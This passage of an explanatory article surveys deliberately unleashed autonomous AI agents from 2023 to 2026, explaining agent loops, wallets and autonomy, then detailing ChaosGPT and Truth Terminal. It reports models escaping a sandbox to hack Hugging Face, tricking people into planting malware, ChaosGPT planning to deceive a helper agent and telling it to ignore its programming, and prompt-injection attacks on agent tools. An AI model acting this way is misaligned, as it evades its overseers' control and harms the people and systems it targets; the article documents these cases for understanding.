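# Deliberately unleashed and long-running autonomous AI agents, 2023–2026

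## What counts as a deliberately unleashed agent

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop by a program that lets it use tools, keep notes and take further steps without a new human request. Most agents do private work, such as writing code, while the person who asked for it watches. Since 2023, some people have instead connected an agent to a social media account, a code repository or a cryptocurrency wallet and left it to run with little or no supervision. Some did it as an experiment or a joke, and others for money. In the earliest well-known case, the operator gave the agent the goal of destroying humanity.

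People usually call such agents "autonomous", a word that causes much of the confusion about them. An agent may write all its posts while a person approves them, pays for the computing and can shut the agent down with one command. Whether someone calls that agent autonomous depends on which of these facts they have in mind.

### One turn of the loop

A language model on its own receives text and returns text. A chatbot shows that text to a person, and nothing more happens until the person types again. In an agent, the text goes to an agent framework, the software around the model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "harness" for the part of this software that runs the loop, executes the tools and manages the turns.

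Suppose an operator (the person or group that sets an agent up, pays for it and can normally stop it) wants to build an audience for a social media account about trains. The operator writes that goal once, in ordinary English, in a settings file. The framework then combines the goal, a description of each available tool (search the web, publish a post, read replies, save a note) and any notes from earlier turns into one long text, which it sends to the model. The model's reply includes a request in a fixed format, for instance to publish a post with a certain wording. The framework reads the request, contacts the social network and publishes the post, so the model never connects to the network directly. The network returns a result, such as confirmation that the post is up or an error because the account has reached its daily limit. The framework adds the result to the text, saves any new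 notes and calls the model again, without anyone typing anything after the original goal.

In the usual set-up, a model retains nothing from one call to the next. An agent that has run for three months is therefore a model plus three months of stored notes, some of which the model reads at every turn. Anyone who can edit those notes can change what the agent does next.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reduces the cycle to gathering context, taking action and observing the outcome. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Newport shortens it to "Ask → Act → Report". He thinks language models are a poor source of plans, and calls it "spectacularly negligent" to give such a loop hacking tools and let it run for days with nobody watching. One can accept his narrower point, that somebody has to set the loop up to run unwatched, even if one doubts his general view of language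 models.

*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that agents can call, supports him on this. It treats autonomy as a matter of how people configure a system, regardless of which tools the system has. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code can complete many steps from a single prompt if its user sets it up that way. The same model with the same tools can therefore run as an assistant or as an unattended agent, and the only difference may be whether the framework stops to ask permission.

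### Models, keys, wallets and memecoins

The model in the loop usually runs on somebody else's computers. With a closed model, only the developer and its chosen hosts hold the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and users reach the model through an API, an interface for sending requests to those hosts' servers. Each request normally carries an API key, a string of characters that identifies the customer. The provider, meaning the company that runs the model and sells access to it, can revoke that key. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model and run it without a provider. (Many operators rent open-weight models from a provider anyway, because it is easier, and then they have a key to lose again.)

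A wallet is a set of cryptographic keys that control digital money on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Whoever holds the keys can spend the money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that this suits software, because a bank requires a verified human. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the academic Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), adds that users can open accounts without registering and that transfers are irreversible. Irreversibility has a drawback, since an agent cannot undo a mistaken payment.

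A memecoin is a crypto token that gives holders no claim on earnings and whose price depends on attention. An agent can attract attention at low cost by posting around the clock, which partly explains why agents and memecoins became linked.

### Where the boundary lies

A deliberately unleashed agent is one that somebody chose to release into public systems with little or no supervision. An agent can qualify whatever its purpose and however badly it performs, so the term can cover an agent that sells snacks as well as one instructed to end civilisation.

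Deliberately unleashed agents differ from the agents that dominated the news in the summer of 2026 because someone chose to release them. That July, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the episode as evidence that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

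Other incidents from the same year are harder to classify. According to Mint's *A user's guide to the universe of rogue AI bots*, testers had given the models internet access in many of the recent cases, while the model in the Hugging Face case hacked its way out of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* covers tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI tried to trick real people into putting malware into an open-source project. When testers supplied a connection, they did so to take a measurement, and Transformer describes the hacks as unintended and unwanted. Someone who receives a phishing email could not tell the difference, but giving a model a connection for a test is a different decision from releasing it to act on the public.

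*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026), an essay for general readers, offers some terms for this. Breaking in is gaining unauthorised access to a system, by technical means or trickery, as human criminals do every day. Breaking out, in plain terms, is leaving an environment meant to confine the AI. Sourbut says both have already happened. He treats full escape and infiltration by an AI insider as hypothetical, though perhaps near. "Full escape" most naturally suggests an AI system that keeps running where its developer can no longer control it.

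An unleashed agent does not need to break out, because its operator never confined it. It often does not need to break in either, because the operator has given it working accounts and passwords, though an agent with a hostile goal might try. Full escape is harder to classify, because an operator could build an agent that nobody, including the operator, can easily recall. The result would resemble an escape, although the agent would not have escaped from anyone. Several projects have deliberately attempted something like this.

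Ordinary malware carries out instructions that its author wrote in advance, while an agent's next step comes from a new call to a model. Malware also runs on machines whose owners never agreed to host it, which is usually not true of agents. The software alone does not settle whether a program is malware, however, because an agent framework that some people install by choice can also be an attacker's payload. Krebs on Security (2026), the site of the reporter Brian Krebs, describes an attack on an AI coding assistant called Cline that began with a prompt injection, which is text written so that a model will treat it as an instruction. The attack left thousands of machines running OpenClaw, a popular agent framework, with full system access and without their owners' consent.

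Assistants that wait for instructions fall outside the definition because a person looks at each result before asking for the next. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* defines a low-autonomy system as one that pauses for approval at frequent checkpoints. People remove checkpoints they find tedious, so whether a system falls within the definition can change with its user's habits. In *Rogue AI*, Furze (2026) mentions an Australian gym-goer who lost a place on a waitlist to somebody else's AI assistant, but does not consider this a case of rogue AI. The assistant's user had presumably asked it for a place in a class. Whether the assistant counts as unleashed depends on how much it did without checking back, so it is best treated as borderline.

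### Who chose, who pays, who can stop it

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that the field has no standard way of measuring autonomy, and adapts the kind of single graded scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. The grades run from a system that can carry out one automated task to a system that performs all its tasks without oversight or control. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, reports that no agent at the top grade is yet in operation.

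A single autonomy grade can mislead, because an agent with a low grade may still have a great deal of freedom to act. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports on agents that sent email, ran commands and managed files for their owners, and rates them L2 on a scale from L0 (no autonomy) to L5 (full autonomy). They could complete well-defined sub-tasks alone, but could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence. An L3 agent would have to notice this and hand control to a human. An L2 agent with an email account and nobody watching may well be more worrying than an L3 agent in the same position, because the L3 agent would ask for help.

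It works better to ask separately who chose the action, who pays, and who can stop the agent.

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) allows an autonomous agent to receive outside input but requires that it remain "the primary locus of decision-making". Its counterexample is trading software on financial exchanges. These programs interact at scale and at speed, but they execute strategies that people at the firms wrote beforehand, so any social behaviour among them belongs to the firms. Language models require finer distinctions, since one person may write the goal, the model may propose a particular action, and another person may approve it. If someone picks one post out of ten drafts, the model wrote the post but the person chose it. Outsiders normally see only the post, so claims about who chose it are hard to check without the logs.

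The question of who pays covers model calls, servers and any paid tools. Qu and colleagues observe that most people still think of agents as "delegated programs", which users launch and a human operator supplies with resources. Their paper considers what would follow if an agent could earn enough to cover its own running costs, the second of four levels on their path to an agent that sustains itself. An agent can easily choose its own actions while someone else pays for them. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* gives the July 2026 agents as an example. They took a long series of actions that nobody had asked for, but they earned nothing, held no funds and bought no computing power, and somebody else paid for every machine they used.

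Several parties can often stop an agent. The operator can end the process, a model provider can revoke the API key, a hosting company can shut down the server, and a social network can suspend the account. Qu and colleagues call termination "trivial" for an agent that still depends on a human sponsor, but they say nobody can disable a wallet at the level of the blockchain's own rules. A company that can cut off an agent may also never learn that the agent exists, or may see no reason to act.

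Allen and colleagues draw a related distinction between intelligence autonomy and execution autonomy. Intelligence autonomy is the extent to which an agent works out for itself what to do. Execution autonomy is the extent to which its program can keep running and act on those decisions without a human being able to interfere. A capable model on a rented server may have a lot of intelligence autonomy, but it has hardly any execution autonomy because the person renting the server can quickly rewrite its goal. A smart contract, a program that a blockchain executes automatically, can have high execution autonomy with little intelligence autonomy. For example, it may only release a payment on a fixed date, but its author may have no way to stop the payment.

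A wallet alone does not make an agent independent. Its keys are typically stored in a file on a machine, and whoever administers that machine can copy them, spend the money or shut the agent down. To give the agent real execution autonomy, the operator must lock everyone out, including themselves. One method uses a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that can conceal a program and its data and certify which program it ran. This hardware can keep a key secret, but the agent still depends on someone to keep the machine powered. Allen and colleagues list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency, and leave it to further research to establish which such threats are realistic.

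An agent that cannot cover its own costs will stop when its sponsor loses interest and stops paying, even if nobody shuts it down.

### The cases

The cases begin in April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. ElizaOS and OpenClaw are frameworks, so each of those entries covers many agents run by many operators. The other entries are single agents or projects.

| Date | Case | What people set running |
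|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | ChaosGPT | An agent with a destructive goal and a Twitter account, on the early framework Auto-GPT |
| Mid-2024 | Truth Terminal | A language model with an account on X (formerly Twitter), later linked to a memecoin |
| Autumn 2024 | ElizaOS, at first called Eliza | A framework for agents with social media accounts and wallets |
| October 2024 | Nous Research and Flashbots experiment | An agent with its account credentials inside sealed hardware |
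| Late 2024 | Spore.fun | Token-issuing agents with a design for producing successors |
| Spring 2025 | Project Vend | An Anthropic model in charge of a small office shop |
| April 2025 | AI Village | A group of models with their own computers, on public view |
| Late 2025 | OpenClaw | A framework for personal agents that run around the clock |
| February 2026 | Attack on a software maintainer | An agent that wrote a derogatory post about a developer who had refused its code (Mint) |
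| 2026 | Gym waitlist (borderline) | A personal assistant that cost a stranger a place (Furze) |

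## A harmful goal without the ability to carry it out: ChaosGPT

In April 2023 an anonymous person gave an AI agent the goal of destroying humanity and posted a video of the result on YouTube. The agent, ChaosGPT, looked up nuclear weapons, failed to recruit a helper and produced some threatening tweets. The episode shows why an agent's goal and its capability should be assessed separately. The owner typed the goal in a few lines of English and could have given the same lines to any model. An agent's capability, meaning what it can bring about, depends on the model, the tools, the accounts and passwords within reach, and how long the agent can keep working.

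### Auto-GPT in spring 2023

ChaosGPT was a modified copy of the agent framework Auto-GPT. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, had released Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023. Users gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. Richards's example was an artificial entrepreneur whose goals, reproduced in *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023), included increasing its net worth and growing a Twitter account.

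Auto-GPT placed these details inside a long standard prompt that listed the available commands, such as searching Google, reading a web page, writing to a file, running Python code and starting another agent. The prompt also set a fixed format for the model's replies: a thought, the reasoning behind it, a short bulleted plan, a self-criticism and one command. Enthusiasts called the resulting loop self-prompting, because after the first turn the model was mostly responding to text that it or the program had produced.

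The bulleted plan was the nearest thing to a task list, and the model wrote it afresh on every turn. (BabyAGI, a simpler project from the same spring, kept a separate list of tasks and re-ordered it as it went.)

Auto-GPT's prompt gave the model's memory limit as about 4,000 words and included an instruction to save anything important to files. Auto-GPT also stored past output as embeddings, lists of numbers that place passages with similar meanings close together, so that it could fetch passages related to the current step. According to the *Auto-GPT* README, the program erased this store every time it started unless the user had chosen one particular database and changed a setting.

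A helper agent was in effect a separate conversation with GPT-3.5, an older and cheaper OpenAI model. The main model could start one by giving it a name, a task and a first prompt, then send it messages.

By default, the user had to respond to each proposed action by typing "y" to approve it, "n" to quit, or feedback for the model. The user could also approve a fixed number of steps in advance. Continuous mode removed the approval step. The developers did not recommend it, and warned that the agent might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorise". Later documentation for the project, now spelled AutoGPT, repeats the warning almost word for word.

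Running forever would also have been expensive. At OpenAI's lowest price for GPT-4 that spring, a 3,000-word prompt cost about twelve cents, and the user paid that on every turn, in addition to the charge for the model's output.

### The run in the video

Know Your Meme's *ChaosGPT* dates the video to 5 April 2023. It opened with continuous mode switched on and, as Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To “Destroy Humanity”* (2023) notes, with the developers' warning on screen. The owner had described the agent as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" and used all five slots for goals:

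1. destroy humanity
2. establish global dominance
3. cause chaos and destruction
4. control humanity through manipulation
5. attain immortality

A copy of this list in *ChaosGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, includes an explanation of each goal. According to the third explanation, the AI causes chaos "for its own amusement or experimentation". If the explanations come from the original set-up, the owner wrote the character's motives as well as its goals.

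Every Auto-GPT agent had to fill in fields for its thoughts, plan and criticism, though viewers could easily take ChaosGPT's entries for a villain thinking aloud. Futurism quotes the entries from its first turn. ChaosGPT's thought was that it needed to find the most destructive weapons available to humans. It planned to search Google for them, "write an article on the topic", and design strategies for using the weapons in its long-term planning. Its criticism was that it would need help from other GPT agents. In *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a developer ran the same basic prompt by hand to get a short story about flowers.

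The search led to a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023), the agent then planned to tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in destructive weapons.

The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that the agent reasoned it would need more power to get such a weapon, and that it could gain this power by manipulating people, provided that it stayed within the law. The legal condition probably came from Auto-GPT's standard prompt, which told every agent to "pursue simple strategies with no legal complications". The owner seems to have left that line in.

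The agent also started a GPT-3.5 helper to research deadly weapons. The helper replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT then produced a plan to deceive the helper and told it to ignore its programming. When this did not work, ChaosGPT went back to searching Google by itself. Vice places the decision to tweet before this exchange, while Decrypt, a cryptocurrency news site, places the agent's turn to Twitter after it.

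The ChaosGPT account posted two tweets that day, fifteen minutes apart. In the first, it called the Tsar Bomba the most powerful nuclear device ever created and asked what would happen if ChaosGPT obtained one. In the second, it called human beings destructive and selfish, and wrote that "we must eliminate them before they cause more harm to our planet". Fox News quotes a later tweet saying that "the masses are easily swayed". By 9 April the account was replying to members of the public, promising one that supporters "will be rewarded under our rule" and urging another to spread the message.

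### The owner's part

The owner set up and modified the software, wrote the persona and the goals, supplied an OpenAI key and turned off the approval step. The owner also opened the Twitter account and the YouTube channel, recorded the run and published it. The program generated the search terms, chose the Tsar Bomba, came up with the idea of using Twitter, exchanged messages with the helper and, as far as anyone can tell, wrote the tweets.

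It is less clear who posted them. Auto-GPT's standard command list that spring had no Twitter command, and there is none among the tools that Futurism lists from the video, which are web browsing, reading and writing files, talking to other GPT agents, and running code. Since this was a modified copy, the owner may have added a Twitter command. The agent could also have written code to post, if it had the account's credentials, or the owner may have copied the text across. The posts of 9 April look as if a person helped, because a single tweet answers two different people, as though somebody had pasted in a batch of comments and published the output. That is only a guess from the format, and badly written added code might have produced the same thing.

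ChaosGPT's only measurable success was getting attention, and much of that came from press coverage of its failure to do anything else. Its audience grew quickly once reporters noticed it. Vice counted two tweets and 19 followers in an article that Know Your Meme dates to 7 April. About a week after the launch, Decrypt reported nearly 6,000 followers. By then the video had more than 119,000 views, and the tweet about eliminating humans had about 112,000.

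It is unclear how the experiment ended. The owner does not seem to have announced or explained an end to it. The video stops after about 25 minutes, and the posts show that somebody was still using the account four days later. One user in the forum thread said that Twitter had banned the account. Another asked how anyone could know that ChaosGPT was still running, since it was only a copy of Auto-GPT and would stop when its owner's laptop was off. The tweets don't show whether it was, because a half-hour run could have produced enough text for several days of posts.

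### GPT-3.5 or GPT-4

ChaosGPT used a model through OpenAI's API, but reports differ on which one. The Decoder names GPT-3.5. Outlook Business implies GPT-4, although it also wrongly attributes Auto-GPT to OpenAI. A user in the forum thread wrote, without giving a source, that the agent was using "mostly GPT-4".

Auto-GPT's design could explain the confusion. It used GPT-4 by default but used GPT-3.5 for simple jobs, including running the helper agents, so GPT-3.5 would have appeared in the video even if the main model was GPT-4. But Auto-GPT also had a GPT-3.5-only mode for people who did not yet have API access to GPT-4, and the owner may have been one of them. The helper ran on GPT-3.5, but the main model remains unconfirmed, and only the owner's settings or OpenAI's records could settle it. The default slightly favours GPT-4, though The Decoder's direct statement is a reason not to be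 confident.

### Why nothing came of it

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a survey of ways AI could cause disasters, describes ChaosGPT as "merely a warning". It notes that the agent could not form long-term plans successfully, hack computers, or survive and spread.

The video shows the agent's weakness in planning. One of the three steps in its opening plan was to write an article. The plan gave no detail on the most important step, working out how to use the weapons, beyond stating that the agent would do it. The agent never turned "obtain a nuclear bomb" into a smaller task it could attempt. Instead, it looked for followers, with no plan for how they would help it get a bomb.

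Poor memory also made long plans harder. Auto-GPT agents often repeated the same sub-task endlessly because, developers said, they had no record of what they had already done. Fetching old passages by similarity does not solve the problem, since a note about planning a search looks much like a note about finishing one. The software was also unreliable, and the developer who ran the prompt by hand spent much of the night fixing bugs and adding missing commands.

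The helper's refusal probably changed little, since a willing helper would have returned more text about weapons, which ChaosGPT could find with Google anyway. The refusal is more interesting as evidence about safety training. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* says the project bypassed the model's safety filters, but the methods visible in the video were a villainous job description and a fixed reply format. The main model went along with them, while the helper did not. The main model had also only read public web pages and written unpleasant tweets so far, which called for little safeguarding.

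Lack of access was a bigger obstacle. The owner had connected the agent to a search engine, some files and perhaps a Twitter account, none of which could get it a weapon. The one tool with more potential was the ability to run code, which would let the agent try to break into other computers. One user in the forum thread worried about this, and another replied that most critical systems have passwords and that the agent had no advantage over an ordinary hacker. That was a fair description of 2023, but whether it stays true depends entirely on the model's skill. A better memory or a more obliging helper would mostly have led ChaosGPT to write more about bombs, whereas a model that was good at hacking could have done real damage with the tools ChaosGPT already had.

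### A performance or an attempt

Many viewers took ChaosGPT as a joke, and much about it supports that view. The agent posted its secret plans on a public account and followed only OpenAI's account. A forum user observed that it made all the classic villain mistakes, perhaps because so much writing about taking over the world is about film and cartoon villains. On this reading, the owner wrote a comic role for the model, which acted it out. Someone on Auto-GPT's chat server objected that the video was not funny, but Vice's reporter disagreed.

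Others took the experiment more seriously. One forum user wanted ChaosGPT shut down immediately, even if its chance of success was tiny, and wrote that the episode had changed their mind about a proposed six-month delay in AI development. Futurism called the experiment "legitimately worrying", mostly because of the human motives behind it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* treats it as an early sign of a wider problem because many groups may want to unleash AIs or have them replace humanity.

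The evidence better fits the view that the owner was putting on a performance. Someone who seriously wanted to kill people would have had little reason to film the attempt and invite an audience. ChaosGPT therefore shows that a person will give an agent such a goal, and switch off the approval step, when success is practically impossible. It is much weaker evidence that anyone would do so with an agent that might succeed, since most pranksters would presumably hesitate.

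The joke is only partly reassuring, because the agent's next step depended on the text in its prompt, and that text would have been the same if the owner had been serious. A prankster who repeated the experiment with a far more capable agent could cause harm without wanting to.

Agents have become far more capable since then. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put GPT-4 at about three and a half minutes. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the point beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable. These are mostly software tasks, so the figures don't show whether an agent could acquire a bomb. They are more relevant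 to whether it could carry out a long plan or hack into computer systems, as OpenAI models did to Hugging Face in July 2026.

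## Autonomy with a human approving the posts: Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal had a larger effect than ChaosGPT, whose owner switched off the approval step but which achieved little. Truth Terminal wrote its own posts, and its owner, Andy Ayrey, a designer and AI researcher from New Zealand, screened them. The posts helped drive a new memecoin, created by someone else, to a value of hundreds of millions of dollars. In October 2024 the agent became famous as an autonomous AI that had made itself a millionaire, though strangers supplied the money.

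### The Infinite Backrooms

In early 2024 Ayrey was spending his evenings talking to Claude 3 Opus, then a new model, through Anthropic's developer interface. According to Pirate Wires, a technology newsletter, he avoided requests that Claude would refuse and drew it into long conversations about consciousness, sex and the void, topics on which its training gave it less guidance. To free up his evenings, he wrote a script that made two instances of Claude talk to each other without him.

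Ayrey's prompts gave one instance ideas about self-awareness and had the other imitate a computer, which moved the second out of its usual role as a helpful assistant. *Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of events posted on the forum LessWrong, adds that the script told both instances they were in a safe environment, gave them a safeword, and promised that Ayrey would intervene if the conversation became dangerous, though he never did. He put the conversations on a website, the Infinite Backrooms, in March 2024.

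The reconstruction also says that Ayrey raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. Doubling the temperature turns a 90–10 split between two possible next words into 75–25. Each word becomes part of the text that the model continues from, so a few unlikely choices can take a conversation a long way from where it started. (The reconstruction originally claimed that Ayrey had retrained Claude. A correction beneath it explains that he only prompted it, partly with the help of other copies of Claude.)

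Ayrey told Pirate Wires that about a third of some 9,000 conversations converged on Hindu, Taoist and Buddhist ideas. In one of them, the two instances invented a religion around "goatse", an obscene shock image from the early web. In their mock scripture, the Goatse Gospel, looking at the image brings insight into the nature of existence. Ayrey then wrote a paper on religions invented by language models, with another instance of Claude as co-author and the Gospel as the case study. The models wrote the Gospel, but Ayrey picked it out of thousands of conversations.

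### A mistake in the training data

Ayrey next wanted a model that would talk to Claude in his place. He fine-tuned Llama 70B, an open-weight model from Meta (that is, he trained it further on a smaller body of text). In *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, the philosopher Lazar (2024) describes this text as Ayrey's conversations with Claude, while the LessWrong reconstruction describes it as about 500 of the strangest Backrooms conversations plus the paper. Ayrey himself mentioned "maybe 500 megabytes" in an interview with Agnew, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. If both figures are right and there was little other material, the average conversation was as long as two novels, so one figure may be a garbled version of the other.

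Ayrey had hoped for a model with his curiosity and self-reflection, but it wrote like the attention-seeking troll he had been as a teenager on internet forums in the early 2000s. He told Pirate Wires that a bug in his code had oversampled the moments when he said something that made Claude refuse, so these came to dominate the training data.

Truth Terminal's persona was in the model's weights, so removing it would have meant training the model again, whereas ChaosGPT's owner could have changed its persona in a minute by editing a few lines of a prompt. Truth Terminal's persona came from Ayrey's old messages and a programming error rather than a detailed design, and Ayrey liked the result enough to give it an account on X.

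### From draft to published post

Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal* dates the account's first post to 17 June 2024. According to the LessWrong reconstruction, the model worked in a simulated command line, where one of the commands published whatever text the model wrote after it. The instructions warned the model that it sometimes got stuck on one thread of thought and told it always to return to Twitter. Lazar adds that the model saw a limited stream of other people's posts, including some replies and direct messages.

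Accounts from October 2024 differ on what happened between the model's command and the published post:

- Lazar wrote that the model could post whatever it wanted, except that Ayrey filtered out racism and selected which posts it replied to. Sexual content was allowed.
- Ettinger, in *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become*, reported that Ayrey had the log-ins for the account but said he did not post to it. Ayrey said he had deleted two posts, both of the goatse image, and that he monitored the bot in real time to reinforce its learning.
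- A note for X's fact-checking scheme, preserved by Birdwatch Archive (2024), stated that the bot wrote the content and its human creator curated and posted it.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because "posting" can mean either writing a post or releasing it. Ayrey could truthfully deny writing the posts while still releasing them. A small number of deletions is also weak evidence of how many drafts he stopped earlier.

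Ayrey's description to Agnew suggests that he steered the text as well as stopping bad drafts. "I select branches on this," he said, and explained that he looked for the salient parts, generated continuations and worked his way towards novelty. A language model can produce several continuations of the same text, and when a person picks one, the model's next output builds on it. For illustration, three continuations at each of ten steps would give 59,049 possible paths, though Ayrey did not say how many branches he compared or how often. Truth Terminal wrote its own posts, but someone else choosing the branches might have given the same model a quite different public character.

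Branch selection also weakens the LessWrong reconstruction's claim that Truth Terminal was a "sleeper agent", a model whose hidden behaviour appears only after a trigger. The reconstruction's evidence is that the account did not mention goatse for three weeks, announced on 5 July that it was turning to a board on the forum 4chan for information, and brought up goatse on 8 July in reply to a user who had mentioned "deep shitposts". If Ayrey was choosing among drafts, the first three weeks may also reflect his choices. The training data was also full of goatse, so the model was likely to bring it up sooner or later.

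The check seems to have widened over time. In 2024 Ayrey described it mainly as a filter for racism. By March 2025, when Pirate Wires interviewed him, he had added a filter to reduce the bot's dealings with crypto accounts, and he mentioned other material he did not let it tweet. In July 2026 Solana Compass' *Truth Terminal*, a guide on a cryptocurrency site, stated that one person approves the posts. It is unclear whether every post needed approval from the beginning, but there is no good evidence that the account ever ran without a person watching it.

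### Andreessen's $50,000

In July 2024 Ayrey posted an image of what Truth Terminal said it would do with $5 million. The post attracted Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, who tweeted "FREE Truth Terminal" on 8 July and began negotiating publicly with the account. Ettinger reports that they first discussed Andreessen buying the bot, and that he then asked whether a grant would do instead. The account replied with a list that included a better processor, $10,000–15,000 for more fine-tuning and $20,000–30,000 for "financial security". It also suggested a stipend for its creator, who it said had been "looking after me for a little while now".

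Andreessen agreed to give $50,000 and sent about 0.87 bitcoin. The Argentine outlet MDZ reports in *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet* that the model first gave a made-up address, and that Ayrey then created a real wallet and corrected the post. MDZ gives no source for this. The story is plausible, because language models often invent such strings. MDZ's claim that the money would have disappeared forever is doubtful, because Bitcoin addresses contain a checksum and wallet software would probably have rejected an invented one.

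According to the LessWrong reconstruction, the money went to Ayrey's wallet. Ettinger could not tell whether the agent interacted with the wallet, and noted that whoever controlled the wallet had moved most of the bitcoin through a series of others. In mid-October Ayrey was still planning to add software that would let the agent see its balance and act on it, so the agent may have had no way to check its balance while people on X were celebrating its fortune.

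### Who created GOAT

The coin that made Truth Terminal famous appeared three months later. The LessWrong reconstruction gives the times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 October, 10:11 pm | Truth Terminal tweets about an imaginary species, "Goatseus Maximus" |
| 10 October, 11:17 pm | An X user links a newly created coin, Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), to the account |
| 11 October, 1:16 am | Ayrey asks Truth Terminal whether it endorses the coin and would buy any |
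| 11 October, 1:28 am | Truth Terminal endorses it |

A person launched the GOAT coin, although many retellings say the AI did. Lazar writes that nobody knows who that person was, and Coinlive, a crypto news site, also credits an anonymous developer. The model supplied the name and, later, the publicity.

The mistake is understandable, because there had been talk of a coin for months. Truth Terminal's plans for Andreessen's money included launching a cryptocurrency, and it had once tweeted about a token named TRUTH. Lazar notes that Ayrey signalled in August that he intended to do something similar. Because GOAT's creator is anonymous, nobody can completely rule out a connection to Ayrey, and Ettinger calls the people behind the coin "supposedly unaffiliated". Ayrey described it as a community meme based on his work, and nothing published so far contradicts him.

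Lazar adds context that helps explain the timing. X was already full of bots that looked for popular memes and promoted new coins based on them. Shortly before GOAT, someone had launched a coin in honour of Fi, another AI account, and Fi then had an exchange with Truth Terminal. An X user asked Truth Terminal for an address on Solana, the blockchain on which GOAT traded, in order to send it some tokens, and Truth Terminal gave one.

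An article on the crypto news site Blockworks, *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*, called the endorsement an "apparently independent choice". That description is generous, because Ayrey asked the question and, by his own account, selected among the model's outputs. He may have published the first answer it gave or rejected several, and only the discarded drafts, if there were any, could show which.

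### What "AI millionaire" meant

GOAT's market value (its latest price times the number of tokens) passed $250 million within a week. Lazar reports that it approached $900 million later in October, and Pirate Wires gives a later figure of $1.3 billion. An early value of $150 million was the combined value of everyone's tokens, though a widely shared post treated it as the AI's own worth.

Truth Terminal's wallet held about 1.93 million GOAT, or about 0.2% of all the tokens. On 20 October the price reached 52 cents, making the holding worth just over $1 million, and people declared the bot the first AI millionaire. The price then plunged because somebody took a spelling mistake as proof that Truth Terminal was human, but it recovered within days. Early buyers could sell at a profit during these swings, while others lost money.

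The fortune was therefore an estimate based on the latest price, and a large sale might have lowered that price. Lazar thought that by late October enough people were trading GOAT for the bot to sell its tokens for a good part of their estimated value. He reports that Ayrey himself held another 1.25 million tokens, then worth more than $800,000. According to IQ.wiki, a crypto encyclopedia, Ayrey disclosed these on 21 October and said that they were gifts and that he had not traded them. He wrote that trading on his inside knowledge of the project would go against his integrity.

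The tokens in Truth Terminal's wallet had also come from other people. A sceptic whom Ettinger quotes pointed out that they were free memecoins and that the bot had made no trading profit on Andreessen's grant. But not all of them were simply gifts. Pirate Wires reports that scammers and fans created thousands of coins in the bot's honour and sent it tokens in the hope of publicity, which was like paying an influencer in advance without a contract. The tactic sometimes worked. The LessWrong reconstruction says that a coin named Russell gained 30% within hours of a brief endorsement on 21 October, and Fartcoin, which took its theme from the bot's tweets, reached a market value of $2.4 billion in January 2025.

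### Choice, payment and control

The model wrote the posts, and Ayrey chose which ones to publish. An unknown person created the coin, and thousands of others bought it. Andreessen and people who sent tokens provided the funds, and a remark by the account about its creator suggests that Ayrey had covered the costs before then. Ayrey could stop the bot at any time because he controlled the program, the X account and the wallet. X could have suspended the account, but Meta could not have withdrawn the model, because Ayrey was using open weights.

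Lazar calls Ayrey the bot's proxy, "the agent's agent". Many people tried to trick Truth Terminal into transferring its money to them, which Lazar considers pointless because the bot could act only through Ayrey. The bot's lack of autonomy made it more secure, because a person still had to sign the transaction even if a prompt injection fooled the model.

Human approval protected the wallet better than it protected the public. Truth Terminal once tweeted about a token because another account had threatened to throw the AI into a bathtub with a microwave. The tweet passed whatever check was in place, presumably because the check was for offensive content such as racism. It took Ayrey some time to start looking for market manipulation as well.

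Attackers can also target the human approver. Pirate Wires reports that an Australian man hacked Ayrey, used the access to defraud buyers and gambled the money away in online casinos. Solana Compass reports that Truth Terminal's own account and wallets were not breached, and that the team moved the funds to new wallets afterwards. Ayrey's reputation was enough to make people buy, so the attacker did not need to fool the model or take it over.

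Ayrey himself makes a more serious argument for the bot's autonomy. He told Agnew that the model had persuaded him to act on its behalf "through the sheer force of its humor and stickiness". He was unsure whether the agent was the model, the bot or the ideas, which other people had spread by making coins out of them. He is right that a text can change what people do, and GOAT got its name from a phrase the model produced. But films and religious tracts also influence people without being able to act alone. Truth Terminal had a great deal of influence but very little of what Allen and colleagues call execution autonomy.

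### Ayrey's case for the experiment

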